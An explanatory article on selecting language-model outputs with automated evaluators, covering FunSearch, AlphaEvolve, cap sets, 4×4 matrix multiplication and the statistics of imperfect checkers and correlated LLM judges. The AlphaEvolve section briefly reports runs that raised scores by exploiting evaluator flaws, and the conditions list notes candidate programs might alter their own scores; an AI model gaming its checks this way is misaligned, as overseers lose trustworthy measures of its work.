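# Selecting AI-generated candidates with automated evaluators, and the limits of what this guarantees

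## How does a program select good answers from an unreliable generator?

Selection with an automated evaluator is a way to get reliable results from an artificial intelligence system that often makes mistakes. One program, the generator, proposes many possible answers to a problem. Another, the evaluator, tests each answer and keeps only those that pass or score well. The generator is now usually a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. Mathematicians have used the method to find new constructions and proofs, and engineers use it to speed up software and design chips.

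### Hard to find, easy to check

The method suits problems where checking an answer takes much less work than finding one. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, though solving it may have taken an hour. For NP-complete problems, a large family that includes many scheduling and routing tasks, a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe no program can always find a solution that fast. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, call such problems "easy to evaluate" and "hard to solve".

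A language model's answers need checking because the false ones read as smoothly as the true ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to training. A model first learns to imitate the statistics of its training text. It learns spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary. If a person's birthday occurs only once in the text, the model has little to distinguish the right date from 364 others that would look just as natural in the sentence. By the paper's analysis, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur exactly once, a model fresh from this first stage should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The paper argues that later training does not remove the habit because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", which rewards guessing. When the researchers asked one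 model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

### Candidates, scores and three ways to search

Each answer that a generator proposes is a candidate. It can be a program, a list of numbers, a proof or anything else a computer can examine. Some evaluators only accept or reject, as a proof checker does. Others give a score, such as the running time of a program or the number of points in a geometric construction. Many do both: they throw out invalid candidates and score the rest. (Authors in this field also write "verifier", "checker", "scorer" or "harness" for the evaluator.)

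An evaluator that scores candidates gives a program more information than one that only accepts or rejects them, because scores show which of two failed candidates came closer to succeeding. The type of evaluator therefore affects which of the three main search procedures the program can use.

Resampling means drawing new candidates until one passes the evaluator, which only has to accept or reject each one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains that this is appealing because sampling can in principle continue indefinitely, and an evaluator that wrongly rejects some good answers only adds a few more draws. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that, across a range of models and tasks, drawing more samples increased the number of problems for which at least one sample was correct. This gain is usable only where a program can recognise the correct answer.

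Best-of-n means drawing a fixed number n of candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. In the notation of *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), a model produces independent responses y₁, …, yₙ to a problem x, a function r gives each a score, and the procedure returns

ŷ = arg max r(x, yᵢ), taken over i = 1, …, n.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that best-of-n sampling needs no extra training and works with almost any model. But unlike resampling, it always returns a candidate, so if all n are bad, the user gets the bad one with the highest score.

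Both of these procedures draw candidates independently, so the ten-thousandth is on average no better than the first. Evolutionary search instead gives high-scoring candidates back to the generator as material for new ones, scores the results, and repeats. Over many rounds the starting points improve, and the generator can reach candidates that it would hardly ever produce from scratch.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

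The current form of the method goes back to FunSearch, a system that Romera-Paredes and colleagues built at Google DeepMind in 2023. Its best-known test was the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of vectors, with coordinates 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors sum to zero when added coordinate by coordinate modulo 3 (so 3 counts as 0). Geometrically, no three lie on a line. The problem is to find how large a cap set can be in a given number of dimensions.

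In two dimensions there are nine vectors, and the check fits on a few lines. Take the four vectors (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). They form four triples:

| Three vectors | Sum |
|---|---|
| (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) | (1,1) |
| (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) | (1,2) |
| (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) | (2,1) |
| (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | (2,2) |

No sum is zero modulo 3, so this is a cap set. Adding (2,2) would break it, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) sum to (3,3), which is zero modulo 3. Adding any of the other four unused vectors would also create a zero sum. No cap set in two dimensions has more than four vectors, according to the table of record sizes in *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden, 2026).

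Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 vectors, and *X-evolve* (2025) gives the number of ways to choose 512 of them as about 10⁷⁷⁹, which is too many to try. Checking one choice is easy, because for any two vectors exactly one third vector brings the sum to zero. A program goes through the 130,816 pairs in the set and looks up whether that third vector is also in it.

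A FunSearch user supplies an "evaluate" function, which scores a candidate solution, and a skeleton, which is a program missing one crucial part. For the cap set problem, the score is the size of the set. The skeleton is a simple loop that starts from an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority vector that does not complete a zero-sum triple. The language model writes only the missing part, a priority function that takes a vector and returns a number. Because the loop excludes zero-sum triples, it always builds a cap set, though a poor priority function yields a small one.

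The search starts from a trivial function that gives every vector the same priority. If the loop takes tied vectors in the order of listing, the result is the set of all vectors without a 2, which in two dimensions is the set in the table and in eight dimensions has 2⁸ = 256 members. From there the system repeats a cycle:

1. It picks two earlier priority functions from its database, favouring high scores and short code.
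2. It writes them into a prompt in ascending order of score, under the names "priority_v0" and "priority_v1", and adds the empty heading of a function named "priority_v2".
3. The language model fills in the body of the new function.
4. An evaluator runs the completed program. It discards programs that exceed the time or memory limit or give invalid output, and stores the others with their scores.

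The database is divided into separate subpopulations, or islands, and both functions in a prompt come from the same island. Every four hours, the system clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the top program from a surviving island. The islands are meant to keep one mediocre idea from taking over. A population can get stuck where every small change makes its programs worse, but with several islands, the system can replace a stuck population without ending the search.

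The model was Codey, a fairly small, fast model that Google had tuned for code but not trained specifically on these problems. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think it used little of the mathematical context and mostly supplied varied, syntactically correct programs with an occasional good idea. They drew on the order of a million samples, typically with 15 processes querying the model and 150 evaluating its output.

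In eight dimensions this produced a cap set of 512 vectors. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) gives the previous record as 496. Only four of 140 runs found a set of 512, but neither the other runs nor the model's unreliability weakens the claim, because anyone can repeat the check on the vectors. Holden's table of November 2026 still lists the set as the best known in eight dimensions, and two transformed copies of it form the outer layers of a new 1,104-vector cap set in nine.

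FunSearch's other cap set result concerned the growth constant, the number C such that the largest cap set in n dimensions has roughly Cⁿ members when n is large. FunSearch raised the proven lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2202. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) has since raised it past 2.2292, still far below the upper bound of about 2.755.

### AlphaEvolve

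Google DeepMind's successor system, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe, keeps the cycle and loosens most of its restrictions.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | one Python function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time per evaluation | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on accelerator chips |
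| Samples from the model | millions | thousands |
| Scores | one | several at once |
| Contents of the prompt | earlier programs | earlier programs with their results, instructions, background literature |

In each round, the system builds a prompt from a parent program and some other programs in the database that serve as inspiration. The model usually responds with a list of edits, each replacing one block of code with another. The system applies the edits, runs the evaluator on the new program and stores it with its scores. Because an evaluation can take many hours of computing, the user can put quick tests first so that only promising programs reach the slower ones. Novikov and colleagues also found that using extra scores often improved results on the one score they cared about. They guess that programs which do well on different measures differ in structure, and so give the model more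 varied material.

For mathematical constructions, the evolving program is often a search procedure. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, give each such program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and score it by what it finds. One slow, compute-heavy call to the language model then starts millions of trials that each take little compute.

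Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. The result that drew most attention was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. A follow-up, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025), gives a method that doesn't need complex numbers. Inside Google, a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, and chip designers there were using the system regularly by May 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Georgiev and colleagues tried it on a wider set of 67 problems, where it again matched the literature in most cases and improved on it in several. It did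 worse where the score did not change smoothly as candidates improved, and some runs raised their scores by exploiting flaws in the evaluator.

### What the language model and the evolution add

Both systems use an old method called generate-and-test. In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1976) described a problem solver as a system that generates possible solutions until one satisfies the test. In their view, its intelligence lay in making good solutions likely to appear early. Genetic programming, which evolves programs through random mutation and recombination, used the same evolutionary cycle decades before FunSearch. Its weakness was that people had to design the mutations by hand for each kind of problem, and most random changes to a program break it. A language model is trained on a great deal of code, and the changes it proposes usually run and often make sense.

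The contribution of the evolutionary part is less clear. When Novikov and colleagues switched it off and gave the model the same starting program every time, results got worse on both tasks they tried. Jiang, Ding and Zhu (2026), in *DeltaEvolve*, tested on five tasks which part of the feedback matters. Hiding the scores from the model while still showing it the best programs made little difference, with the result on one optimisation task falling from 2.642 to 2.578. Showing it randomly chosen earlier programs with their scores lowered the result on that task to 1.429. These results suggest that the evaluator helps by determining which programs the model sees.

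In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested several methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, giving every method the same $20 budget. Plain best-of-n matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on four of the nine. A slightly more elaborate baseline, which shows the model a random handful of earlier programs that ran without error, did so on six. This seems at odds with the collapse that Jiang and colleagues saw under random choice, but neither result is conclusive, because the tasks, models and budgets differ and Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. The simple baselines also fell well short of AlphaEvolve on some problems. For the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, both baselines reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, against AlphaEvolve's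 593, though AlphaEvolve probably used far more computing power.

The clearest finding from Gideoni and colleagues is that people can improve results by changing the evaluator they write. On one problem from Fourier analysis, where lower is better, all the methods had stopped at 0.3521. The researchers then reformulated the problem by changing the evaluator so that the search covered a larger class of functions. With the same budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482.

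## What does a strict evaluator guarantee?

The evaluator also determines how far anyone can trust the result. If it is sound, meaning that it accepts only candidates with some property P, then a search that returns only accepted candidates returns only candidates with P. This holds whether the generator is an excellent language model, a poor one or a program that outputs random characters.

### A poor generator costs time

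Let p be the probability that a single sample has P. Assume that samples are independent and that the evaluator accepts every sample with P. The search draws one sample, and with probability 1 − p it fails and is back where it started. The expected number of samples E therefore satisfies

E = 1 + (1 − p)E,

which gives E = 1/p. If one sample in a thousand is good, so that p = 0.001, the search needs 1,000 samples on average. Individual searches vary widely around that average, because the chance of at least one success in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

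| Samples drawn | Chance of at least one success when p = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 2,995 | 95% |
| 4,603 | 99% |

If p is zero, the search never returns anything. A user who sees only failures can't tell whether p is zero or just small. Three thousand failures in a row would be surprising if p were 0.001, but they are compatible with many smaller values, including zero.

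A sound evaluator may also be incomplete and reject some good candidates, for example because they run past a time limit. If it accepts only a fraction c of the candidates with P, the expected wait rises from 1/p to 1/(cp). An evaluator that throws away half the good answers doubles the wait in the example to 2,000 samples, but it still lets no wrong answer through. The real danger is that it rejects every good answer this generator can produce, in which case the search never ends. (Once an evaluator sometimes accepts wrong answers, the quality of the generator matters again.)

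### Earlier uses of the argument

Programmers applied this reasoning to ordinary software long before language models. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) describes programs that return a certificate with each answer, so that a simpler program can check the answer and the user doesn't have to trust the program that found it. For example, when asked for the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, a certifying program returns 21 together with −3 and 7. The checker confirms that 21 divides both inputs and that −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any number that divides both inputs must also divide that sum, so no common divisor is larger than 21.

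George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) applies the idea to programs from strangers. The receiving computer has a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory a program may read. The sender has to find a proof that the program obeys the policy, which may be hard, and attach it to the program. The receiver works out from the code itself what the proof has to establish, then checks the proof. If someone tampers with the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

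Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) applied the argument to language models in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They argued that the models of the time could neither plan reliably nor check their own plans. In their proposal, the model generates a plan, external critics test it, and any faults they find go into the next prompt. On block-stacking puzzles, with a standard plan checker as the critic, GPT-4 reached a correct plan within 15 rounds in 82% of cases. In the other 18%, the checker found a fault in every plan, so a user would have known that GPT-4 had not yet found a correct one. Models have become much better at planning since 2024, but the guarantee does not depend on how well they plan.

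### Conditions

The argument protects a user only if four things are true:

- The evaluator really is sound. This includes the software underneath it, and even proof checkers have had bugs.
- P is the property the user wants. Under Necula's scheme, a network filter can obey the memory rules perfectly and still discard the wrong traffic.
- The candidate cannot alter the evaluator. Many candidates are programs, and a program that runs alongside its evaluator may be able to change its own score. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving local corrections for global constructions in combinatorics*, recommends treating the evaluator as "immutable mathematics", since changing it changes what the experiment means.
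- People read the result as claiming only what the evaluator checked. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, uses the name "claim drift" for the slide from a claim that the evidence supports to a stronger one that it doesn't.

Claim drift can happen even with a formal proof. In November 2026, OpenAI published a proof that any arithmetic circuit for multiplying two n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the Lean version covers only circuits that do not use division, so citing it as verification of the full theorem overstates what Lean checked.

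### Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications meets all four conditions. The 2 × 2 case shows how such methods work. The schoolbook method uses eight multiplications, and Volker Strassen found in 1969 that seven are enough. The top right entry of the product should be a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Two of Strassen's seven products are

ρ₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and ρ₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂.

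Adding them cancels the a₁₁b₂₂ terms and leaves the correct entry. The saving comes from reusing the same products in other entries.

Any method of this kind amounts to a table of coefficients. For 4 × 4 matrices A and B, it has the form

AB = L₁(A)R₁(B)P₁ + … + L₄₈(A)R₄₈(B)P₄₈,

where each L(A) is a weighted sum of the entries of A, each R(B) is a weighted sum of the entries of B, and each P is a fixed matrix that distributes the product among the output cells. Multiplying everything out gives one coefficient for every combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an output cell, which makes 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096. In a correct method 64 of them equal 1 and the rest equal 0. If all 4,096 are right, the method works for every pair of matrices, because the letters can stand for any numbers.

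AlphaEvolve evolved a numerical optimiser, which adjusts the coefficients to make the error small. A small error is not enough, because for some problems of this type, a formula with too few products can get arbitrarily close to the right answer without ever reaching it. Novikov and colleagues therefore had the evaluator round every coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer. A product of three such numbers is a multiple of 1/8, which a computer stores exactly in binary, so the test itself has no rounding error. They also asked the language model for solutions close to such values, and the optimiser it wrote included a penalty that pulled coefficients towards them.

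This evaluator is sound but incomplete, because its rounding would make it reject a valid method that needed a coefficient of 1/3. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, which asks for a method with 47 multiplications, uses a less restrictive exact test. The test accepts any fraction and many irrational numbers written in symbolic form. It requires "1/2" instead of "0.5" to keep out approximate arithmetic.

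AlphaEvolve's final output is a list of numbers, which cannot alter the program that reads it. Other people can rerun the test on software they trust. Agarwal (2026), in *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition*, did this for a related family of 48-multiplication methods and confirmed all 4,096 coefficients in exact arithmetic.

### Kakeya sets: many tests and then a proof

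A finite test settled the matrix question because the 4,096 coefficients fully determine the identity. Many mathematical claims cover infinitely many cases, and a program can test only some of those cases. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 41 × 41.

Georgiev and colleagues had this difficulty with Kakeya sets. The points here have coordinates from 0 to p − 1, where p is now a prime number and arithmetic is modulo p. A Kakeya set is a set of these points that contains a full line in every direction, and the aim is to make it small. They wanted a construction for infinitely many primes, so they had AlphaEvolve write programs that take p as an input, and scored each program by the average relative size of its sets over many large primes. A good score is evidence, but not proof, that a construction works in general.

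They got from evidence to proof with two other Google systems. Deep Think, a reasoning model, received the construction and produced a formula for the size of the set, with a proof in ordinary mathematical language. In three dimensions one construction gave

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

for primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5 the formula gives 53, and counting the points of the construction also gives 53, out of 125. The researchers made comparisons of this kind for several primes, and took agreement as a sign that the proof was probably right. For certainty, in one instance they had AlphaProof, which writes proofs for Lean, turn the argument into a formal proof. Only at that stage did a strict evaluator check the general claim.

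AlphaProof could handle only fairly simple proofs whose ingredients were already in Lean's library. Deep Think's proof for four dimensions involved elliptic curves, which AlphaProof could not handle, and gave no exact formula to compare with the counts. The researchers checked that proof and the one for five dimensions by hand. Bérczi, who used AlphaEvolve on three other problems in combinatorics, scored its programs on fixed test sets and presents the results as conjectures.

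### What acceptance does not show

Acceptance does not show that a candidate is the best possible. The certificate for 21 proves that no common divisor is larger, but nobody has a similar proof that 48 multiplications is the minimum. A 47-multiplication method exists for arithmetic modulo 2, but whether fewer than 48 are enough for complex numbers is an open question. It is listed in Epoch AI's *Open Problems*, a collection of unsolved problems for which a program can check any proposed solution. Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that 48 is the minimum. Agarwal proved that shortening one particular 48-multiplication method would require replacing at least 13 of its 48 terms. That helps explain why small changes do not improve it, but a quite different method could still be shorter.

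Acceptance also does not measure importance. The 48-multiplication method set a record for small matrices but did not affect the record for large ones. For large n × n matrices, theorists compare methods by their exponent, the power of n at which the number of operations grows. Applied repeatedly to blocks within blocks, the 48-multiplication method has an exponent of about 2.7925, against 2.8074 for Strassen's, but other methods had already reached 2.3711 by 2024. OpenAI has since proved that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable, and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) explains and extends that result. OpenAI's lower bound of November 2026 shows that no method can have a smaller exponent.

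An important result can also go unnoticed. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that researchers outside OpenAI spotted a second discovery in the company's lower-bound paper. The paper proves that the size of a logic circuit that checks whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than the list. Theorists had wanted a bound of this kind since the early 1970s. Tel Aviv University's Or Zamir thinks this result may matter more than the theorem in the paper's title.

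An accepted proof may be hard to learn from. In a 2025 discussion of the Kakeya proof in the Lean community's chat archive, one user noticed many steps that looked redundant. Eric Wieser replied that, as he understood it, the aim had been to make sure the argument was correct, and nobody had tidied it up for readers. Epoch AI warns that a 47-multiplication method might come from sheer computing power and teach mathematicians nothing. People can sometimes supply the explanation afterwards. Doğan and colleagues list seven other papers that simplify or extend OpenAI's proof that 9/4 is achievable.

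Finally, a correct method may be slow or inaccurate in use. The number 48 leaves out additions, subtractions and multiplications by constants. The first version without complex numbers needed 315 of these, which Dumas, Pernet and colleagues reduced to 204 in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026). If every operation takes the same time, the main terms of their formulas imply that this version is faster than a well-optimised form of Strassen's method only for matrices with more than about 24 million rows. For variants that first convert the matrices to another representation, the threshold is a few thousand rows. Computers also usually round numbers as they calculate, and some methods magnify the resulting errors. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives a 48-multiplication method that also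 passes the exact test and has smaller errors, but the best version of it that Dumas and colleagues know needs about 25% more operations than their own.

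## What happens when an evaluator sometimes accepts wrong answers?

Few evaluators reject every wrong answer. Test suites miss bugs, and language models that grade answers pass some wrong ones. The reliability of an accepted answer then depends on the generator as well as the evaluator, and it can be far lower than the evaluator's error rate suggests.

### The share of accepted answers that are right

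Let p be the share of the generator's answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the evaluator accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Suppose p = 0.2, t = 1 and f = 0.05. Out of 1,000 answers, 200 are right and all of them pass. Of the 800 wrong ones, 5% pass, which is 40. So the evaluator accepts 240 answers, and 200 of them, or 83%, are right. In general the share is

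pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

On a harder task with p = 0.01, the same evaluator accepts all 10 right answers and about 50 of the 990 wrong ones, so only 17% of the accepted answers are right. Screening for a rare disease has the same problem. Even with a fairly accurate test, most positive results are false because so few of the people tested are ill.

Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are p to 1 − p. Acceptance multiplies these odds by t/f, where t is the probability that the evaluator accepts a right answer and f is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. At p = 0.01, the odds start at 1 to 99. For 99% reliability they have to reach 99 to 1, so t/f must be 99 × 99 = 9,801. If the evaluator accepts every right answer (t = 1), it can accept no more than about 1 in 10,000 wrong ones. To show this with 95% confidence, a user would have to run the evaluator on roughly 30,000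 wrong answers without a single acceptance.

Incompleteness also matters more here than it did with a sound evaluator. Rejecting half the right answers only doubled the wait then, but now it halves t and therefore the odds that an accepted answer is right. In the first example, it would lower the reliability from 83% to 71%.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) give a real case of low p in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025 they ran a Google DeepMind research agent on 700 of Paul Erdős's problems that a public database listed as open. The agent includes a checker for proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, and 212 answers passed it. Mathematicians could clearly judge 200 of these and found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed. If every answer the checker rejected was wrong, p was about 9% and f about 22%. If some were right, f was higher. The checker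 was still useful because it left the mathematicians with 212 answers to read instead of 700.

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions in many subjects, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the answers. GPT-5.5 got 45.6% of all the questions right, and 59.0% of the answers that passed the check were right. Since 52% of the answers passed, Gemini accepted about 67% of the right answers (t) and about 39% of the wrong ones (f), so passing the check multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only 1.7.

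### More attempts

Because resampling throws away every rejected answer, it makes no difference to an accepted answer's reliability on a given task whether it came on the third attempt or the three-hundredth. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance that a search of up to N attempts returns a right answer as

(pt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where s = pt + (1 − p)f.

Here s is the chance that a single attempt passes. The first factor is the share from the previous section, which N does not affect. The second is the chance that at least one of N attempts passes, which rises towards 1 as N grows. With p = 0.01, t = 1 and f = 0.05, ten attempts return some answer 46% of the time and a right one 8% of the time. A hundred attempts almost always return an answer, but it is right only 17% of the time, and further attempts do not improve this. The search also looks deceptively fast,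 because it stops after 17 attempts on average, whereas with a sound evaluator it would need 100.

Iyengar also proves that false acceptances lower the chance of success by at most N × f, compared with an evaluator that has the same t and never accepts a wrong answer. If f is 1 in 10,000, the reduction over a search of 100 attempts is at most one percentage point.

Across a mixture of tasks, extra attempts make the accepted answers less reliable. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 50 easy ones with p = 0.5 and 50 hard ones with p = 0.001, and an evaluator with t = 1 and f = 0.01. Accepted answers are 99% right on the easy tasks and 9% right on the hard ones. The easy tasks nearly all produce an accepted answer within a few attempts, so later attempts go almost entirely to the hard ones:

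| Attempts allowed per task | Right answers returned | Wrong answers returned | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 50 | 5 | 90% |
| 100 | 53 | 31 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 54 | 46 | 54% |

Going from 10 attempts to 1,000 adds four right answers and 41 wrong ones. Real sets of tasks are often this uneven. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 128 competition mathematics problems correctly 27% of the time on average. If the problems were all equally hard, 10 attempts at each would produce at least one right answer on 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

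### The Princeton experiment

Much of the enthusiasm for resampling came from *Large Language Monkeys*, in which Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems in open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. With five attempts, the DeepSeek model also solved more problems than the stronger GPT-4o did with one, at less than a third of the price.

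On competition mathematics, where the researchers had no program to check the answers, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of problems with 100 samples and 98.4% with 10,000. But when they had to choose one answer, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the best method improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The software results depend on imperfect tests. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests gave different results on different runs of the same candidate. In a set of programming contest problems, the tests rejected some correct solutions to 35 of the 122 problems that the researchers could check. The 56% counts every problem for which a candidate passed the tests, so it includes any false acceptances.

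Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined those false acceptances in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They tested models from small ones such as Vicuna 7B and CodeGen up to GPT-4o on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. For each model, they had at least 200 samples per HumanEval task (1,000 for one weak model that rarely passed) and 50 per MBPP task. They used each set's standard tests as the evaluator. They then ran the accepted programs on much larger sets of tests and assumed that those that passed were correct.

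One task is to return the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also dropped the decimal part of every number, so 2.5 became 2. The program passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

For each model, Stroebl and colleagues calculated what share of the programs that passed the standard tests were correct. Since more attempts cannot raise this share on a given task, it is the accuracy the model would reach with unlimited attempts. The share was lower for weaker models, and it rose almost linearly with single-attempt accuracy. For many of the weaker models, it was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so they could not have matched GPT-4o with any amount of resampling. Most of the difference came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks they analysed, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong.

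One experiment tested how many attempts a user should allow. A correct program earned one point, a wrong program that the evaluator accepted lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and finding no passing program earned nothing. The score ignored the cost of computing. The researchers shuffled each model's 200 samples 1,000 times and averaged the score for every possible limit. When the penalty for a wrong program was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. If the penalty is high enough, the best choice is not to use the model at all.

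The limit is low because each rejection is evidence that the task is hard. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on the results for Llama 3.1 8B. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, and the generator solves them 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The evaluator accepts every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The chance that the task is easy drops from 58% to 17% after one rejection and to 3% after two. A program accepted on the first attempt is therefore right 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third. If accepting a wrong program loses as many points as accepting a right one gains, the third attempt loses points on average.

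The pattern varied between models. For the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models, the share of wrong programs rose slowly with the number of attempts, so the best limit on attempts was much higher when mistakes carried a small penalty. The researchers found no explanation for this. The models they tested are now old and the tasks were simple, but the ceiling follows from the formula and applies to any generator whose evaluator accepts some wrong answers.

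### Stronger generators and stricter evaluators

Later work found that f, the share of wrong programs that the evaluator accepts, depends on the model that writes the programs as well as on the evaluator. Iyengar used the same HumanEval data as the Princeton experiment to measure f for 17 models and found that it rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar calls this a replication of the Princeton result, but Stroebl and colleagues measured a different quantity, the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is higher for weaker models.

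Both can be true because strong models write fewer wrong programs. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and f is 1.5%, then 88% of its accepted programs are right. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and f is 31%, then 97% are right. A user who switches to a better generator therefore has to measure f again.

The other assumption is that the evaluator is fixed. A test suite either passes a program or doesn't, but many evaluators give a score, and the user chooses the lowest score to accept. Each threshold has its own t and f, and plotting t against f for all thresholds gives the ROC curve. A stricter threshold lowers both numbers, which makes the search longer, but if f falls faster than t, the accepted answers become more reliable.

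Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *ROC-n-reroll* that as the threshold gets stricter, t/f approaches the slope of the curve at its lower left corner, where f is zero. If that slope is 100 and p = 0.01, the odds of a right answer can rise from 1:99 to at most 100:99, so about half of accepted answers are right at best. Accuracy reaches 100% only if some threshold rejects every wrong answer and still accepts some right ones, or if the curve is infinitely steep at the corner.

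Early results are therefore a poor guide to later ones. A search with a small budget uses a lenient threshold, while a large budget allows strict thresholds at the opposite end of the curve. Dorner and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answer school mathematics questions, and used two larger models from the same family as evaluators. With few samples, accuracy was the same with either evaluator, and a clear gap appeared only with more samples.

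A strict threshold can also lower the success rate when there are few attempts. Iyengar studied a coding agent on real software problems, with a language model scoring its solutions. With one attempt per problem, the agent solved 32.5%. Discarding solutions that scored below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because some of the discarded solutions were correct and the agent had no further attempts.

### When a second evaluator helps

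If one evaluator lets too many wrong answers through, an obvious remedy is to require the approval of another. How much this helps depends on how often the second evaluator accepts the wrong answers that the first has already accepted. Take p = 0.01 again, and two evaluators that each accept all right answers and 5% of wrong ones:

| Share of the first evaluator's false acceptances that the second also accepts | Combined f | Share of accepted answers that are right |
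|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 0.25% | 80% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 29% |
| 100% (identical errors) | 5% | 17% |

A third evaluator with independent errors would bring the share to 99%. If all three made the same errors, it would stay at 17%.

Language models used as judges make many of the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main test. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% if their errors had been independent. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the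 best single judge.

A standard formula converts the overlap into a number of independent votes. If n judges have errors with an average correlation r, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Kohli's judges had r = 0.39, which gives 2.2 votes, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could raise this above 2.6. People disagree about many of these items, so some of the shared errors may come from unclear questions. Kohli's allowance for difficulty, however, explained only 7% of the shortfall in the main test.

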